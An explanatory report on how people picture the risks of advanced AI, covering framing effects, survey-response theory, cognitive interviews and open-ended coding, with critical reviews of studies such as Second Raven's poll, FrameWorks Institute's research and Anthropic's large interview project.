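# How people picture the risks of advanced AI before being told what to think, and how those pictures change

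## What is a default frame, and why does it matter for opinions about AI risk?

Researchers who study perceptions of AI risk look at what people think could go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI), how likely they think it is, and what changes their minds. They use surveys, interviews and experiments to study members of the public, as well as the AI researchers and forecasters whose estimates newspapers and governments quote. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work on the public using a database of some 1,800 questions from 218 studies from 2014 to 2023. Most of the public-opinion questions in the database are about AI in general, and many of the surveys rely on respondents already knowing what AI is.

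Anyone who answers the question "How likely is AI to destroy humanity?" has to decide for themselves what it means. "AI" could be a chatbot, a military drone, a robot from a film or a future machine more capable than any person. The destruction could come from a machine that turns on its makers, a terrorist who designs a virus with a machine's help, or a war that starts with a false alarm. "Destroy" could mean that everyone dies, or that civilisation collapses and some people survive. "Likely" could mean one chance in ten or better than even. The period could be ten years, a century or all of time, and because a longer period can only raise the chance, two people with identical beliefs may give different numbers.

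The kind of AI people picture can by itself change how threatening AI seems to them. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Autonomy raised the perceived threat of AI more than sentience did. The researchers supplied the descriptions, so the experiments don't show which kind of AI people picture unprompted.

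Answers also depend on who might be harmed. Pauketat and colleagues cite a nationally representative 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of US adults thought AI might harm them personally, 65 per cent thought it might harm future generations, and 69 per cent thought it might harm people in the United States. When a question mentions only "harm", respondents pick the victim themselves.

### Default frames, message frames and framing effects

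*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) defines a "decision frame" as a person's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this frame partly to the wording of the problem and partly to the norms, habits and character of the person reading it. In this report, a default frame is the interpretation of a subject that a person uses when nobody has supplied one. A message frame is the interpretation offered by a text, a question or a speaker. A framing effect is the difference in answers caused by presenting the same subject in different ways.

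Default frames are an ordinary part of understanding language. *Background Papers*, a set of papers by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues on what psychology could offer survey research, describes a passage about sorting items into groups, finding facilities and not doing too many things at once. Readers can make almost nothing of it until they learn that it is about laundry, and then every sentence makes sense. In another example, a man borrows an axe. If he is Thoreau, readers infer a log cabin; if he is Raskolnikov, from *Crime and Punishment*, they infer a murder. Readers constantly fill gaps like this, without sharply separating what must be true from what is probable. A respondent who hears "AI" and thinks "robot" may therefore not notice having chosen an interpretation. Even a common term like "energy crisis" meant different things to different kinds of people.

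Changing the label does not necessarily change what people picture. In a 2018 survey that Dreksler and colleagues discuss, researchers asked which applications used "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", and the choice of term made little difference to the answers. This is some evidence that people associated the terms with overlapping ideas at the time, but the question was about where the technology is used, and people might well distinguish the terms when they think about danger.

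### Same facts, or different facts?

"Framing" can mean two different things. Equivalence framing describes logically identical facts in different words or numbers, while emphasis framing stresses one aspect of a subject over others.

Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem is the standard case of equivalence framing. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between these programmes:

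- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

Of this group, 72 per cent chose A. Another group of 155 read the same story with the programmes described by their deaths:

- Under Programme C, 400 people die.
- Under Programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do.

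Only 22 per cent chose C. Yet A and C are the same programme, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 dead, and B and D are the same gamble. All four have an expected result of 200 survivors. The share choosing the certain option fell by 50 points because the wording changed. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. The two wordings describe the same facts but set different reference points. If the reference point is that everyone dies, saving 200 people is worth more than a third of saving 600, so the certain rescue looks better than the gamble. If the reference point is that nobody dies, losing 400 people feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble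 looks better than the certain loss. The full theory also adjusts for how people weigh probabilities, but the direction of the result does not depend on that here.

A strict AI counterpart to the disease problem would compare "a 5 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity" with "a 95 per cent chance that it does not". Messages about AI seldom come in such pairs. The disease problem works because its readers must accept the figures as exact scientific estimates, and nobody can offer exact estimates of what advanced AI will do. An article on AI and employment and an article on AI and extinction describe different events, with different facts, victims and often time spans, so the comparison is one of emphasis.

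This affects what a shift in answers can show. If two groups answer differently after reading equivalent descriptions, the wording has swayed at least one of them in a way that is hard to defend. But when one group reads about unemployment and the other about extinction, different answers may not be inconsistent, because one group has learned or remembered something the other has not. A person can reasonably be more worried after hearing a reason to worry. Whether a message changed anyone's answers is a separate question, which researchers settle by comparing people who read it with people who did not.

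Emphasis can strongly affect people's answers even when the wording of the question stays the same. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a Cold War experiment in which 37 per cent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked the other half of the sample whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73 per cent then agreed to admit the communist reporters. The earlier question had brought fairness between the two countries to mind. But emphasis does not always work. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) tested changes in how questions framed an issue and found support for an effect in two of four issue areas.

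### Where a frame enters an answer

Tourangeau and colleagues describe four steps in answering a survey question: understanding it, recalling relevant information, making a judgment, and reporting an answer. A frame can affect each step.

A default frame probably has most of its effect at the stage of understanding. Effortmark's *Book review* of a later book by Tourangeau and two co-authors lists the smaller operations within each step, including linking the key terms of the question to relevant concepts. For the question about humanity's destruction, this is when a respondent takes "AI" to mean a chatbot or a killer robot. A definition, an introductory paragraph or an earlier question on a related subject can introduce a message frame at this point.

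How people interpret "AI" shapes which examples they recall. Someone who thinks of an autonomous machine will search memory for films and news about such machines, while someone who thinks of office software may remember a mistake it made last week. People also fill in missing details as they retrieve memories, so they can remember a half-forgotten headline as more complete than it was.

At the judgment step, respondents combine what came to mind, deciding, for example, how much weight to give a vivid story against years of uneventful use. Answering a question about probability also requires turning a general unease into a number. A message that focuses on one danger can change the weights, and so can a number the respondent has just seen.

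When people report a judgment, they must fit it to the response format, such as a percentage box or a choice between "very likely" and "somewhat likely", which limits what they can express. Tourangeau and colleagues note that respondents also edit their answers, leaving things out to avoid embarrassment and inventing things to avoid disappointing the interviewer.

The steps need not run in order, and some respondents pick an answer before the interviewer finishes reading the question. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) still found the model useful but wanted it supplemented because it neglects motivation and the social side of an interview. For example, a bored respondent may understand the question but choose the first acceptable answer.

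Researchers who study AI opinion seldom check how the people they intend to survey understand their questions. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys on AI and found that 38 lacked feedback from participants at the design stage. The established check is the cognitive interview, in which an interviewer asks people how they understood a question and how they arrived at their answer. Without it, a researcher who uses "AI" to mean "a future system smarter than humans" can easily publish a percentage based on answers from people who had something else in mind.

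### Is there an opinion there to find?

Researchers disagree about whether a survey answer reports an attitude the respondent already holds. The traditional view is that it does, but people contradict themselves when asked the same question again. Zaller and Feldman show interviews from January and June 1980 in which the same Americans answered the same questions on relations with Russia and on government services. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and chance alone could have produced about 30 per cent agreement.

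The political scientist Philip Converse offered an explanation in 1964. As Zaller and Feldman summarise it, many people have no meaningful attitude on the issue and politely choose an option anyway, almost at random. Christopher Achen and others replied that people do have stable "true attitudes", but that vague survey language makes them hard to express accurately. Both sides assume that attitudes are stored, but they disagree about how many people have one.

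Zaller and Feldman reject the idea that most people have a fixed attitude on most issues. In their model, people have "considerations", which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue over the other. Most people hold considerations on both sides, and they answer a question by averaging whichever ones are prominent in their minds at that moment. Chance and recent thought determine which ones those are. One respondent, a teacher, demanded more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

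These accounts predict different things about stability:

- If Converse is right, a group with real attitudes should repeat its answers, and everyone else's answers should scatter without pattern.
- If people hold true attitudes and report them imperfectly, each person's answers should scatter around a fixed point, and better questions should reduce the scatter.
- If people answer from considerations, each person should still have a long-run leaning, but answers should move with whatever has recently come to mind. They should be steadier among people who have thought about the issue a good deal, and most movable among people with reasons on both sides.

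People with a real leaning can still give inconsistent answers. Suppose four-fifths of the considerations a person holds point towards worry about AI. If she answers each time from a single consideration drawn at random, she gives the same answer in two interviews only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). If she draws three each time and goes with the majority, the figure rises to about 81 per cent, even though her views are the same.

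In 1987, Zaller and Feldman tested the idea by asking people what had gone through their minds as they answered questions about jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans, then repeating the interview a month later. Among respondents whose remarks were evenly split, 50 to 59 per cent repeated their answer, depending on the issue, compared with 87 to 96 per cent of those whose remarks all favoured one side. The evenly split groups had only 7 to 11 people, and coders disagreed about 10 to 15 per cent of the material, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. More surprisingly, mixed remarks within a single interview barely predicted whether people would change their answer. The conflict was between what people said in one interview and what they said in the next, as with the teacher, who felt no conflict on either occasion. Zaller and Feldman took this as a sign that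 answers change more because people interpret the question differently than because they remember different things. If this carries over to AI, the default frame would be the main thing to watch.

The evidence does not prove the model, since two of its three parts cannot be tested directly. People who believe in true attitudes also expect answers to vary widely around a long-run leaning, so repeated interviews alone will not show which view is right. Reactions to context are better evidence. In work that Zaller and Feldman cite, question order shifted answers by an average of 19 points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue that mattered to them, and did not shift other people's answers. Zaller later accepted that the fuller model in his 1992 book overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

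AI seems to be a subject with considerations on both sides. Dreksler and colleagues cite an Office for National Statistics survey of British adults in which 28 per cent saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14 per cent saw more benefits than risks, and 43 per cent said the two were equal. That 43 per cent could include people with good reasons on both sides, whom a message might sway either way, and people with no view who chose the middle answer to be polite.

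### Which harm?

People asked about "AI risk" may have very different harms in mind. Extinction means every human dies. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Deliberate misuse means a person, group or state uses AI to hurt others, for instance by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Job loss means employers use AI in place of workers. Present harms are those that AI systems already in use can cause, such as bias, where a hiring or lending system treats some groups worse than others.

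Extinction is an outcome, while loss of control and misuse are ways things could go wrong. Either could lead to extinction or to much less harm, so the three don't form a scale from mild to severe. For example, humanity might lose control of its machines and survive under them. A respondent who expects this should answer "no" to a question about extinction and "yes" to one about extinction or disempowerment, so the two percentages are not interchangeable.

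Respondents raise harms of very different sizes. In a survey of 10,000 people in eight countries that Tahaei and colleagues describe, fears ranged from job loss and social isolation to significant threats to humanity. According to Dreksler and colleagues, most people in North America and Europe do not expect AI to take their own jobs in the next few years, although people generally think it is more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it. Pauketat and colleagues report that 48 per cent of US adults agreed in 2023 that AI is a likely cause of human extinction. Some of them may have been picturing a rogue machine, and others a human enemy with a new weapon. The first group might want limits on how autonomous AI systems become, while the second might care more about who gets to use them.

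## How do interviews reveal what people had in mind when they answered?

Pollsters can count the people who think AI is a likely cause of human extinction, but that doesn't show what each of them was picturing. To find out, researchers have to ask them, which they do in cognitive interviews. Survey researchers mostly use these interviews to catch faulty questions before a survey goes out, but they can also use them to explain answers people have already given.

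### How a cognitive interview works

The interviewer usually starts by asking the respondent to think aloud, which means reading the question and saying whatever comes to mind while working out an answer. The interviewer stays quiet except to remind the respondent to keep talking. A respondent might say, "Extinction, so, robots like in the films. Well, not in my lifetime. Two per cent." She has pictured a robot and considered only the years she expects to live, although the wording of the question required neither.

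Some people find it hard to think aloud, so the interviewer also asks respondents to paraphrase the question. If someone paraphrases "human extinction" as "a disaster that kills a lot of people", they have answered a different question from the one on the screen.

Then come follow-up probes. The interviewer prepares some of them in advance and improvises others when a respondent says something puzzling. Take a question from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. It asks what probability respondents put on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a result of "future AI advances". An interviewer testing this question on the public could ask:

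- What were you picturing when you read "future AI advances"?
- What would "severe disempowerment" look like? Would people still be alive?
- Who or what caused the disaster you had in mind, and did anyone intend it?
- What period of time were you thinking about?
- How did you settle on that number rather than one half as big or twice as big?
- Was there anything you wanted to say that the answer box didn't allow?

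The probes should not suggest an answer. An interviewer who asks "Were you thinking of killer robots?" introduces a message frame into an interview meant to uncover the default frame.

Researchers then code the transcripts, which means labelling passages by what they contain, such as "AI means robot" or "period: own lifetime", and looking for patterns across people. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, did this by hand with 25 interviews for *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* (2021). Its researchers looked for what people took for granted as well as what they stated outright. When someone held two conflicting views of AI, the researchers judged which one the person used more often and relied on more in reaching conclusions. They compared notes after a first round of coding, went back to the transcripts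 where they disagreed, and generally reported only the patterns they found in a large majority of the interviews.

Finally, the researchers revise the question and test it on new people, since the first respondents have already learned its intended meaning. If respondents assumed different time periods, the researchers can add "within the next 100 years". If half of them pictured chatbots, the researchers can add a definition of AI. But a definition is a message frame, so the revised question no longer measures what people think about "AI" as they ordinarily understand it. Whether that matters depends on the survey's purpose.

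### Has anyone tested a question about extinction this way?

According to the AI Impacts *FAQ*, researchers who tested its survey in interviews said aloud, as they took it, what the questions meant to them and how they would go about answering. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, from 2016, also used interviews with machine-learning researchers at an earlier stage, to develop the questions.

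The *FAQ* does not report what the test respondents said about extinction, but it lists uncertainty about what experts imagine as one of the survey's most serious weaknesses. The survey asks everyone about "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which presents the 2023 survey, each respondent then got one of three further questions because some respondents might have had less severe outcomes in mind. One is the question quoted above, another adds "within the next 100 years", and the third asks about the same outcomes resulting from human inability to control future advanced AI systems.

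All three variants still put extinction and disempowerment together. AI Impacts deliberately combined them to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity without killing everyone. As a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's probability refers to literal extinction. Some respondents commented on risks other than extinction, and AI Impacts concedes that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "disempowerment". Having respondents talk aloud can expose this kind of ambiguity, but it remains if the researchers decide to keep the wording that causes it.

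Interviews about people's views on risk differ from interviews about how they understand survey questions, though the two are easily confused. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) mentions structured interviews in which Vael Gates had around 100 AI experts explain their views on AI risk. Such interviews can show what experts believe and why, but they don't show how the same experts would interpret a particular survey question, which anyone quoting the resulting percentage needs to know.

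### A poll repeated with an interviewer

The most direct attempt to find out what people picture when they answer an AI poll is *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a Substack post from Second Raven that names no author and has not been peer reviewed. It starts from two American polls from 2025 that seemed to disagree. Second Raven reports that Ipsos found 42 per cent saying AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 41 per cent saying the reverse, while Pew found 50 per cent concerned about AI and only 10 per cent excited.

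On 30 October 2025, Second Raven asked a census-matched sample of 500 US adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." Half agreed and 20 per cent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had pictured a futuristic AI unlike anything they use.

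The post gives more weight to whether people had considered any effects of AI on society, such as lost jobs, surveillance or misinformation. Only 36 per cent had, while most people had judged AI by what it did for them personally, such as finding information or saving time. Among those who had considered effects on society, 31 per cent agreed that the benefits were greater and 39 per cent disagreed. Among everyone else, 62 per cent agreed and 10 per cent disagreed.

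These figures fit together. Weighting each group by its size gives back the overall result:

- Agree: 0.36 × 31 + 0.64 × 62 = 50.8 per cent
- Disagree: 0.36 × 39 + 0.64 × 10 = 20.4 per cent

Second Raven expects opinion to turn as more people weigh AI's effects on society. If 60 per cent of people did so and each group kept answering as it does now, agreement would fall to 43.4 per cent (0.60 × 31 + 0.40 × 62) and disagreement would rise to 27.4 per cent (0.60 × 39 + 0.40 × 10).

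| Share of people who consider society | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (as found) | 51% | 20% |
| 60% | 43% | 27% |
| 87% | 35% | 35% |

The post predicts "a sharp reversal in net opinion". But on its own figures, equal numbers would agree and disagree only if about 87 per cent of people considered society when answering, so more people would still agree than disagree after a large change in how people framed the question.

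Even this calculation assumes that people who started thinking about society would answer like those who already do. Nothing in Second Raven supports that assumption, because the study did not assign anyone a frame. People already worried about AI may be more likely to think about its effects on society, in which case reminding a contented user about unemployment might not change their answer. Respondents' verdicts could also have influenced what they talked about. They gave their verdict first, and someone who has just said that AI has more drawbacks needs drawbacks to mention. Many of the obvious ones, such as job losses and misinformation, are social.

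About 102 of the 500 people disagreed with the statement, and roughly 70 of them (69 per cent) had considered society, compared with about 56 of the 254 or so who agreed (22 per cent). These figures don't show whether thinking about society made people more negative or whether people who were already negative talked about society more. To find out, researchers would have to prompt a random half of the sample to think about society before asking the question.

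The way Second Raven classified people could also have widened the gap. All its examples of societal considerations are harms or worries. A respondent who hopes AI will cure diseases is also thinking about society, but in its post Second Raven doesn't explain how it classified such people, or give the interviewer's follow-up questions or the coding rules. If it counted hopes for society as personal benefits, that classification produced part of the gap.

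Chance is a smaller problem. The 31-point difference in agreement between the two groups is too large to be due to chance. Within the societal group, disagreement led agreement by 8 points, which could easily be chance in a group of about 180 people.

The study also explains less of the conflict between Ipsos and Pew than the post claims. Second Raven never asked the Pew question. When it repeated the Ipsos statement, 20 per cent disagreed, compared with the 41 per cent it attributes to Ipsos. The post calls its result familiar and doesn't explain the difference. Different answer options or a different sample could account for it. People who dislike AI may also be less willing to be interviewed by an AI.

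Most respondents thought about their own use of AI, probably in part because the statement referred to "products and services", which are things people buy and use. A question about "artificial intelligence" in general, or about its effect on the country, could produce a share quite different from the 36 per cent found here.

### What people think AI is

The FrameWorks Institute has studied the subject for longer, using interviews, discussion groups and experiments from 2020 to 2024. It focused throughout on bias and social harm, especially in policing, health care and child welfare, and did not set out to measure what people believe about extinction. But its researchers kept encountering fears of machines taking over, and what happened to those fears gives some evidence of where they come from.

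The research for *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* began with 25 interviews in October 2020, each lasting about two hours. Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues (2021) call these cognitive interviews, but they were meant to uncover shared assumptions about technology rather than to test a survey question. The interviewers first asked broad, open questions about what "artificial intelligence" means and let participants steer the conversation, then turned to particular uses.

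Participants mostly took "AI" to mean any new and impressive technology. They thought of Alexa and Fitbit more readily than of robots taking over, although robots came up too. They seldom mentioned search engines or the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. They knew that data was "fed" into a system that then "spits out" a result, but had little idea what happened in between.

How participants pictured AI also determined which dangers they noticed. Many thought that AI made predictions by watching people. They expected an AI that helped the police to watch for crimes through cameras, and one that helped social workers to watch for child abuse. One person suggested implanting chips in children at risk. Few feared a surveillance state, because they assumed that the watching would affect only people who did wrong. They blamed errors on "glitches" and harm on "bad actors",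 so they saw little wrong with the technology itself.

Participants' views on whether AI could replace people depended on what they meant by intelligence. When they thought of it as stored information, they reasoned that a machine with access to the whole internet must be superior, but when they thought of it as feeling and creativity, they found the idea of a machine looking after children or patients absurd. The same person could use both meanings, as Zaller and Feldman's account of mixed considerations would suggest.

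These interviews took place two years before ChatGPT, and the list of familiar devices is now dated. Second Raven's respondents, five years later, thought first of chatbots. The habit of judging AI as a product seems to have lasted longer. Conklin and colleagues found that when people were pushed to think about AI and society, they turned to what money could buy, either expensive gadgets for the rich or cheap automated services for those who could not afford a human. Most of Second Raven's respondents also judged AI as customers would.

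### Definitions that calmed people down

FrameWorks Institute next looked for messages that would change these assumptions, and reported the results in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) and the details in a methods supplement from May 2026. The researchers held 100 short interviews, 50 in December 2022 and 50 in August 2024, in which people talked about AI, read a message and talked again.

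They also ran a pilot survey of 250 people on how to define AI. Participants first wrote a definition of their own. Four themes ran through these:

- AI mimics human intelligence and can do what humans do.
- Humans create AI, and it depends on their input, programming and design.
- AI is computation, such as machine learning and mathematical algorithms.
- AI is a sentient, autonomous entity.

The supplement doesn't report how many people expressed each idea, so the list shows the range of default frames but not how common each one is.

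Participants then rated nine statements about AI, read one of five definitions, and rated the statements again. Every definition described AI as a way to find patterns in, or make connections across, large amounts of data. One added that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". Afterwards, 21 per cent said that their understanding of AI had changed. FrameWorks Institute found that ratings improved in the second round and concluded that reading a definition is enough to improve understanding. But the pilot had no group that rated the statements twice without reading a definition, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the definitions rather than from seeing the statements again.

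In August 2023, the researchers tested definitions and other messages in six two-hour discussion groups of six people each. According to the FrameWorks Institute, some participants in these groups and in the short interviews had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. They seemed reassured when they read that AI isn't conscious, and they began to talk about it as a technology under human control. Concrete examples of unfair treatment by the police or health insurers also moved the group discussions away from AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

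If hearing that AI isn't conscious calms someone's fear, they were probably picturing a conscious machine. This is useful evidence of how people picture AI by default, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. A system could escape human control, or help someone make a weapon, without being aware of anything. People who are reassured this way were worried about something other than what most researchers mean by loss of control.

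The finding seems slightly at odds with the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, in which describing an AI as autonomous raised its perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did. The fourth theme in the pilot suggests how both could be true. If people assume that sentience and autonomy go together, hearing that AI has no consciousness may also persuade them that it cannot act alone. FrameWorks encouraged this inference in some of its messages by going straight from the absence of consciousness to the need for human design and interpretation.

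The evidence for reassurance comes from conversations in which participants could hear one another and may have guessed what the organisers hoped for. The FrameWorks Institute also has a stake in the outcome, because it wants the public to support regulation aimed at bias and considers it a misconception that AI is an intelligent being that threatens humanity. It has since turned the findings into advice for campaigners in *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

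The three experiments, with a total of 7,867 US adults, give firmer evidence on a narrower question. The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of 32 short messages or no message before answering questions, then compared each message's readers with the people who had read nothing. A message about AI "echoing" the interests of the powerful led to 6.5 per cent more agreement that biased generative AI causes harm, while a version about echoing society's biases led to 1.75 per cent more. Two messages about the people involved in making AI led to 4.4 and 6.2 per cent less agreement that AI doesn't need humans.

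Random assignment makes it likely that the messages caused the larger differences. But in many of the messages, people read that biased AI harms minorities and the poor, and they were then asked whether it harms minorities. Some may just have repeated what they had read half a minute earlier. With 32 messages and several outcomes, a few results would also look significant by chance. People were not asked how likely AI is to take over or kill everyone. The closest items were statements such as "AI can develop a consciousness", so the experiments cannot confirm the reassurance that the researchers saw in the groups. The order of the work is also unclear, because the supplement dates the experiments to between July 2022 and March 2023 but describes the August 2023 groups as helping to shape them.

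### Interviews conducted by AI

FrameWorks' 25 interviews took 50 hours. An AI interviewer can talk to thousands of people at once, in their own languages, and ask each of them follow-up questions. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by Claude about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews in 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude also assigned each transcript to categories.

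The most common worry was unreliability, which 26.7 per cent of people raised, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3 per cent. Only 6.7 per cent raised existential risk, a category that included uncontrollable AI as well as extinction. More people may fear a catastrophe than mentioned one, because the interviewer asked about their hopes first. It asked what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then whether AI could develop in ways contrary to that vision or to what they valued. Someone who has just wished for an assistant to handle their email is likely to think next of an assistant that makes mistakes with it.

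A larger distortion comes from who took part. Anthropic interviewed active users of Claude who chose to spend time talking to it, and the company itself says they had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. By its measure, 67 per cent of them felt positive about AI, and the figure was at least 60 per cent in every country. People who had tried Claude and given up, or who refuse to use AI because it frightens them, were largely missing.

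More interviews of the same kind would not help. In a random sample of 80,508 people, a percentage would typically be accurate to within about a third of a point, compared with about four points in a random sample of 500. But that margin covers only the error due to chance in who is selected. Suppose that half of a country uses AI, and that 70 per cent of users and 30 per cent of non-users feel positive about it, so the true figure for the country is 50 per cent. As a survey of users alone gets larger, its result will tend to get closer to 70 per cent.

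Second Raven did better here by matching its sample to the census, although a sample that matches the public in age or income may still differ in its feelings about AI. Its post doesn't report how many people quit after learning that their interviewer was a machine. Using human interviewers for some of the sample would have shown whether this mattered.

Anthropic's interviews are more useful for showing the variety of things people had in mind and how their hopes and fears go together. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic argued that the order of its questions could not fully explain such pairings, because their strength varied by topic. That argument is reasonable, but the percentages still can't be generalized beyond the people who took part.

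### Do people know what they were thinking?

All of this work assumes that people can report what was in their minds. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged this in 1977, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about why someone would act that way, because they cannot observe the cause directly.

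A respondent in an AI poll could do the same. She may disagree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks because she feels vaguely uneasy, or because a chatbot annoyed her that morning. When the interviewer asks what she had in mind, she mentions unemployment because it is a respectable thing to worry about. The transcript then records a societal frame that played no part in her poll answer.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of people's reports about their own thinking depends on what they are asked and when. People can report fairly well what they are attending to during a task, but they do much worse when asked later to explain why they acted as they did. Thinking aloud is therefore more reliable than a discussion afterwards, and "What were you picturing?" is a more reliable question than "Why did you say that?" Second Raven asked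 people what they were picturing, but did so after they had answered.

A cognitive interview can also succeed without explaining why people answered as they did. If a respondent paraphrases "AI" as "robots", she has shown how she reads the word, whether or not robots are the reason for her fear, and the researcher can see that the question needs work. Default frames are harder to detect because people seldom notice that they have interpreted anything. The FrameWorks researchers therefore looked for what their participants took for granted. This approach is sensible, but it relies on the analyst's judgment instead of the respondent's self-knowledge, and another team might draw different conclusions from what participants left unsaid.

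Probing can also create the frame it appears to reveal. Many of Anthropic's interviewees began by wishing for higher productivity, then spoke of time with their families when the interviewer asked what that would make possible. Anthropic interprets this second answer as their real desire, but it could equally be a new thought that the question prompted. That possibility is worth taking seriously if, as in Zaller and Feldman's model, people answer from whatever has recently come to mind, because a probe can bring new things to mind. The same doubt applies to Second Raven's result. Second Raven put people in the societal group if they considered at least some effects on society, so an interviewer who asked "Anything else?" three times would probably have put more people there than one who asked once.

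Interviewers can reduce their influence on what people say by getting the survey answer before they probe, as Second Raven did, which at least keeps the probes from changing that answer. They can use the same neutral probes in the same order with everyone. They can also put the question to a comparison group without think-aloud instructions and see whether the answers differ.

A few interviews can show researchers whether people commonly misread a question, so the usual complaint about small samples is partly misplaced. If a fifth of the public takes "AI" to mean robots, the chance that 15 randomly chosen people include nobody who does is 0.8 to the power of 15, or under 4 per cent. If only one person in twenty shares a reading, 15 interviews would miss it 46 per cent of the time, and 25 would miss it more than a quarter of the time. FrameWorks Institute defends its 25 interviews by citing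 saturation, the point at which new interviews stop revealing new patterns. This defence is reasonable for ideas that most people share, but weaker for minority views and for groups that the sample barely included. Only one of the 25 participants had no education beyond high school.

A few dozen interviews are too few to show how common a frame is. To measure this, researchers can add one open-ended follow-up question to an ordinary survey and code the replies from hundreds of randomly chosen people. For example, they could ask about the chance of extinction, then ask "What did you imagine happening?" and count how many of those who answered 10 per cent were thinking of a machine, a war or a virus.

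## What do people say about AI and its dangers when nothing is suggested to them?

People answer an open question in their own words, with no list to choose from. This keeps most of the researchers' ideas out of the answers, but researchers must then turn hundreds or thousands of sentences into percentages, and how they do this can change the result.

### From sentences to percentages

Researchers usually sort open-ended answers with a coding scheme, a list of categories with rules about what belongs in each. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders, asked British adults to name likely causes of human extinction. It counted rising sea levels as climate change, but not hurricanes, and separated "AI" and "robots" from technology in general. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more attention to such risks, asks a similar question and counts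 "computers" as a mention of AI. The answer "computers" could therefore count as AI in the second survey but not in the first.

Coding rules leave room for judgment, so ideally two people should code the same answers separately and compare results. When a category is rare, they can agree on most answers by chance. If each coder labels a random 9 per cent of answers "AI", they will agree on 83.6 per cent of answers (0.09 × 0.09 plus 0.91 × 0.91), mostly because both leave the label off. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In this example, 90 per cent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.39, or (0.90 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836). Checking someone else's labels is a weaker test than coding afresh, because the checker has already seen a label. Rethink Priorities used this weaker test in Britain, where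 people reviewed categories assigned by a language model, GPT-4o-mini.

For very large collections of answers, researchers can use automatic clustering. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a program groups the answers whose numbers are close. Researchers don't have to guess the categories in advance, as they do with a coding scheme, which tends to push unexpected ideas into "other". But the program groups answers mostly by subject, so it can put two people in the same group when they mention a subject for opposite reasons.

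### Twelve thousand metaphors

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, applied clustering to the largest collection of this kind. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited over 12,000 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, with about 1,000 in each month of the study. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had people complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". After discarding answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, they had 11,790 metaphors.

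The program found 50 clusters and left about a fifth of the answers outside all of them. The researchers then merged the clusters by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors", for example combining one about stringing ideas together with one about a chef mixing ingredients. They added each stray answer to the nearest group if it was close enough, which left about 10 per cent of answers ungrouped.

People most often compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) or a search engine (9 per cent). Assistants and robots followed at 8 per cent each, then computers at 7 per cent. Only 1 per cent compared AI to a god, and 57 people, or 0.5 per cent, called it a thief, usually of other people's art or jobs.

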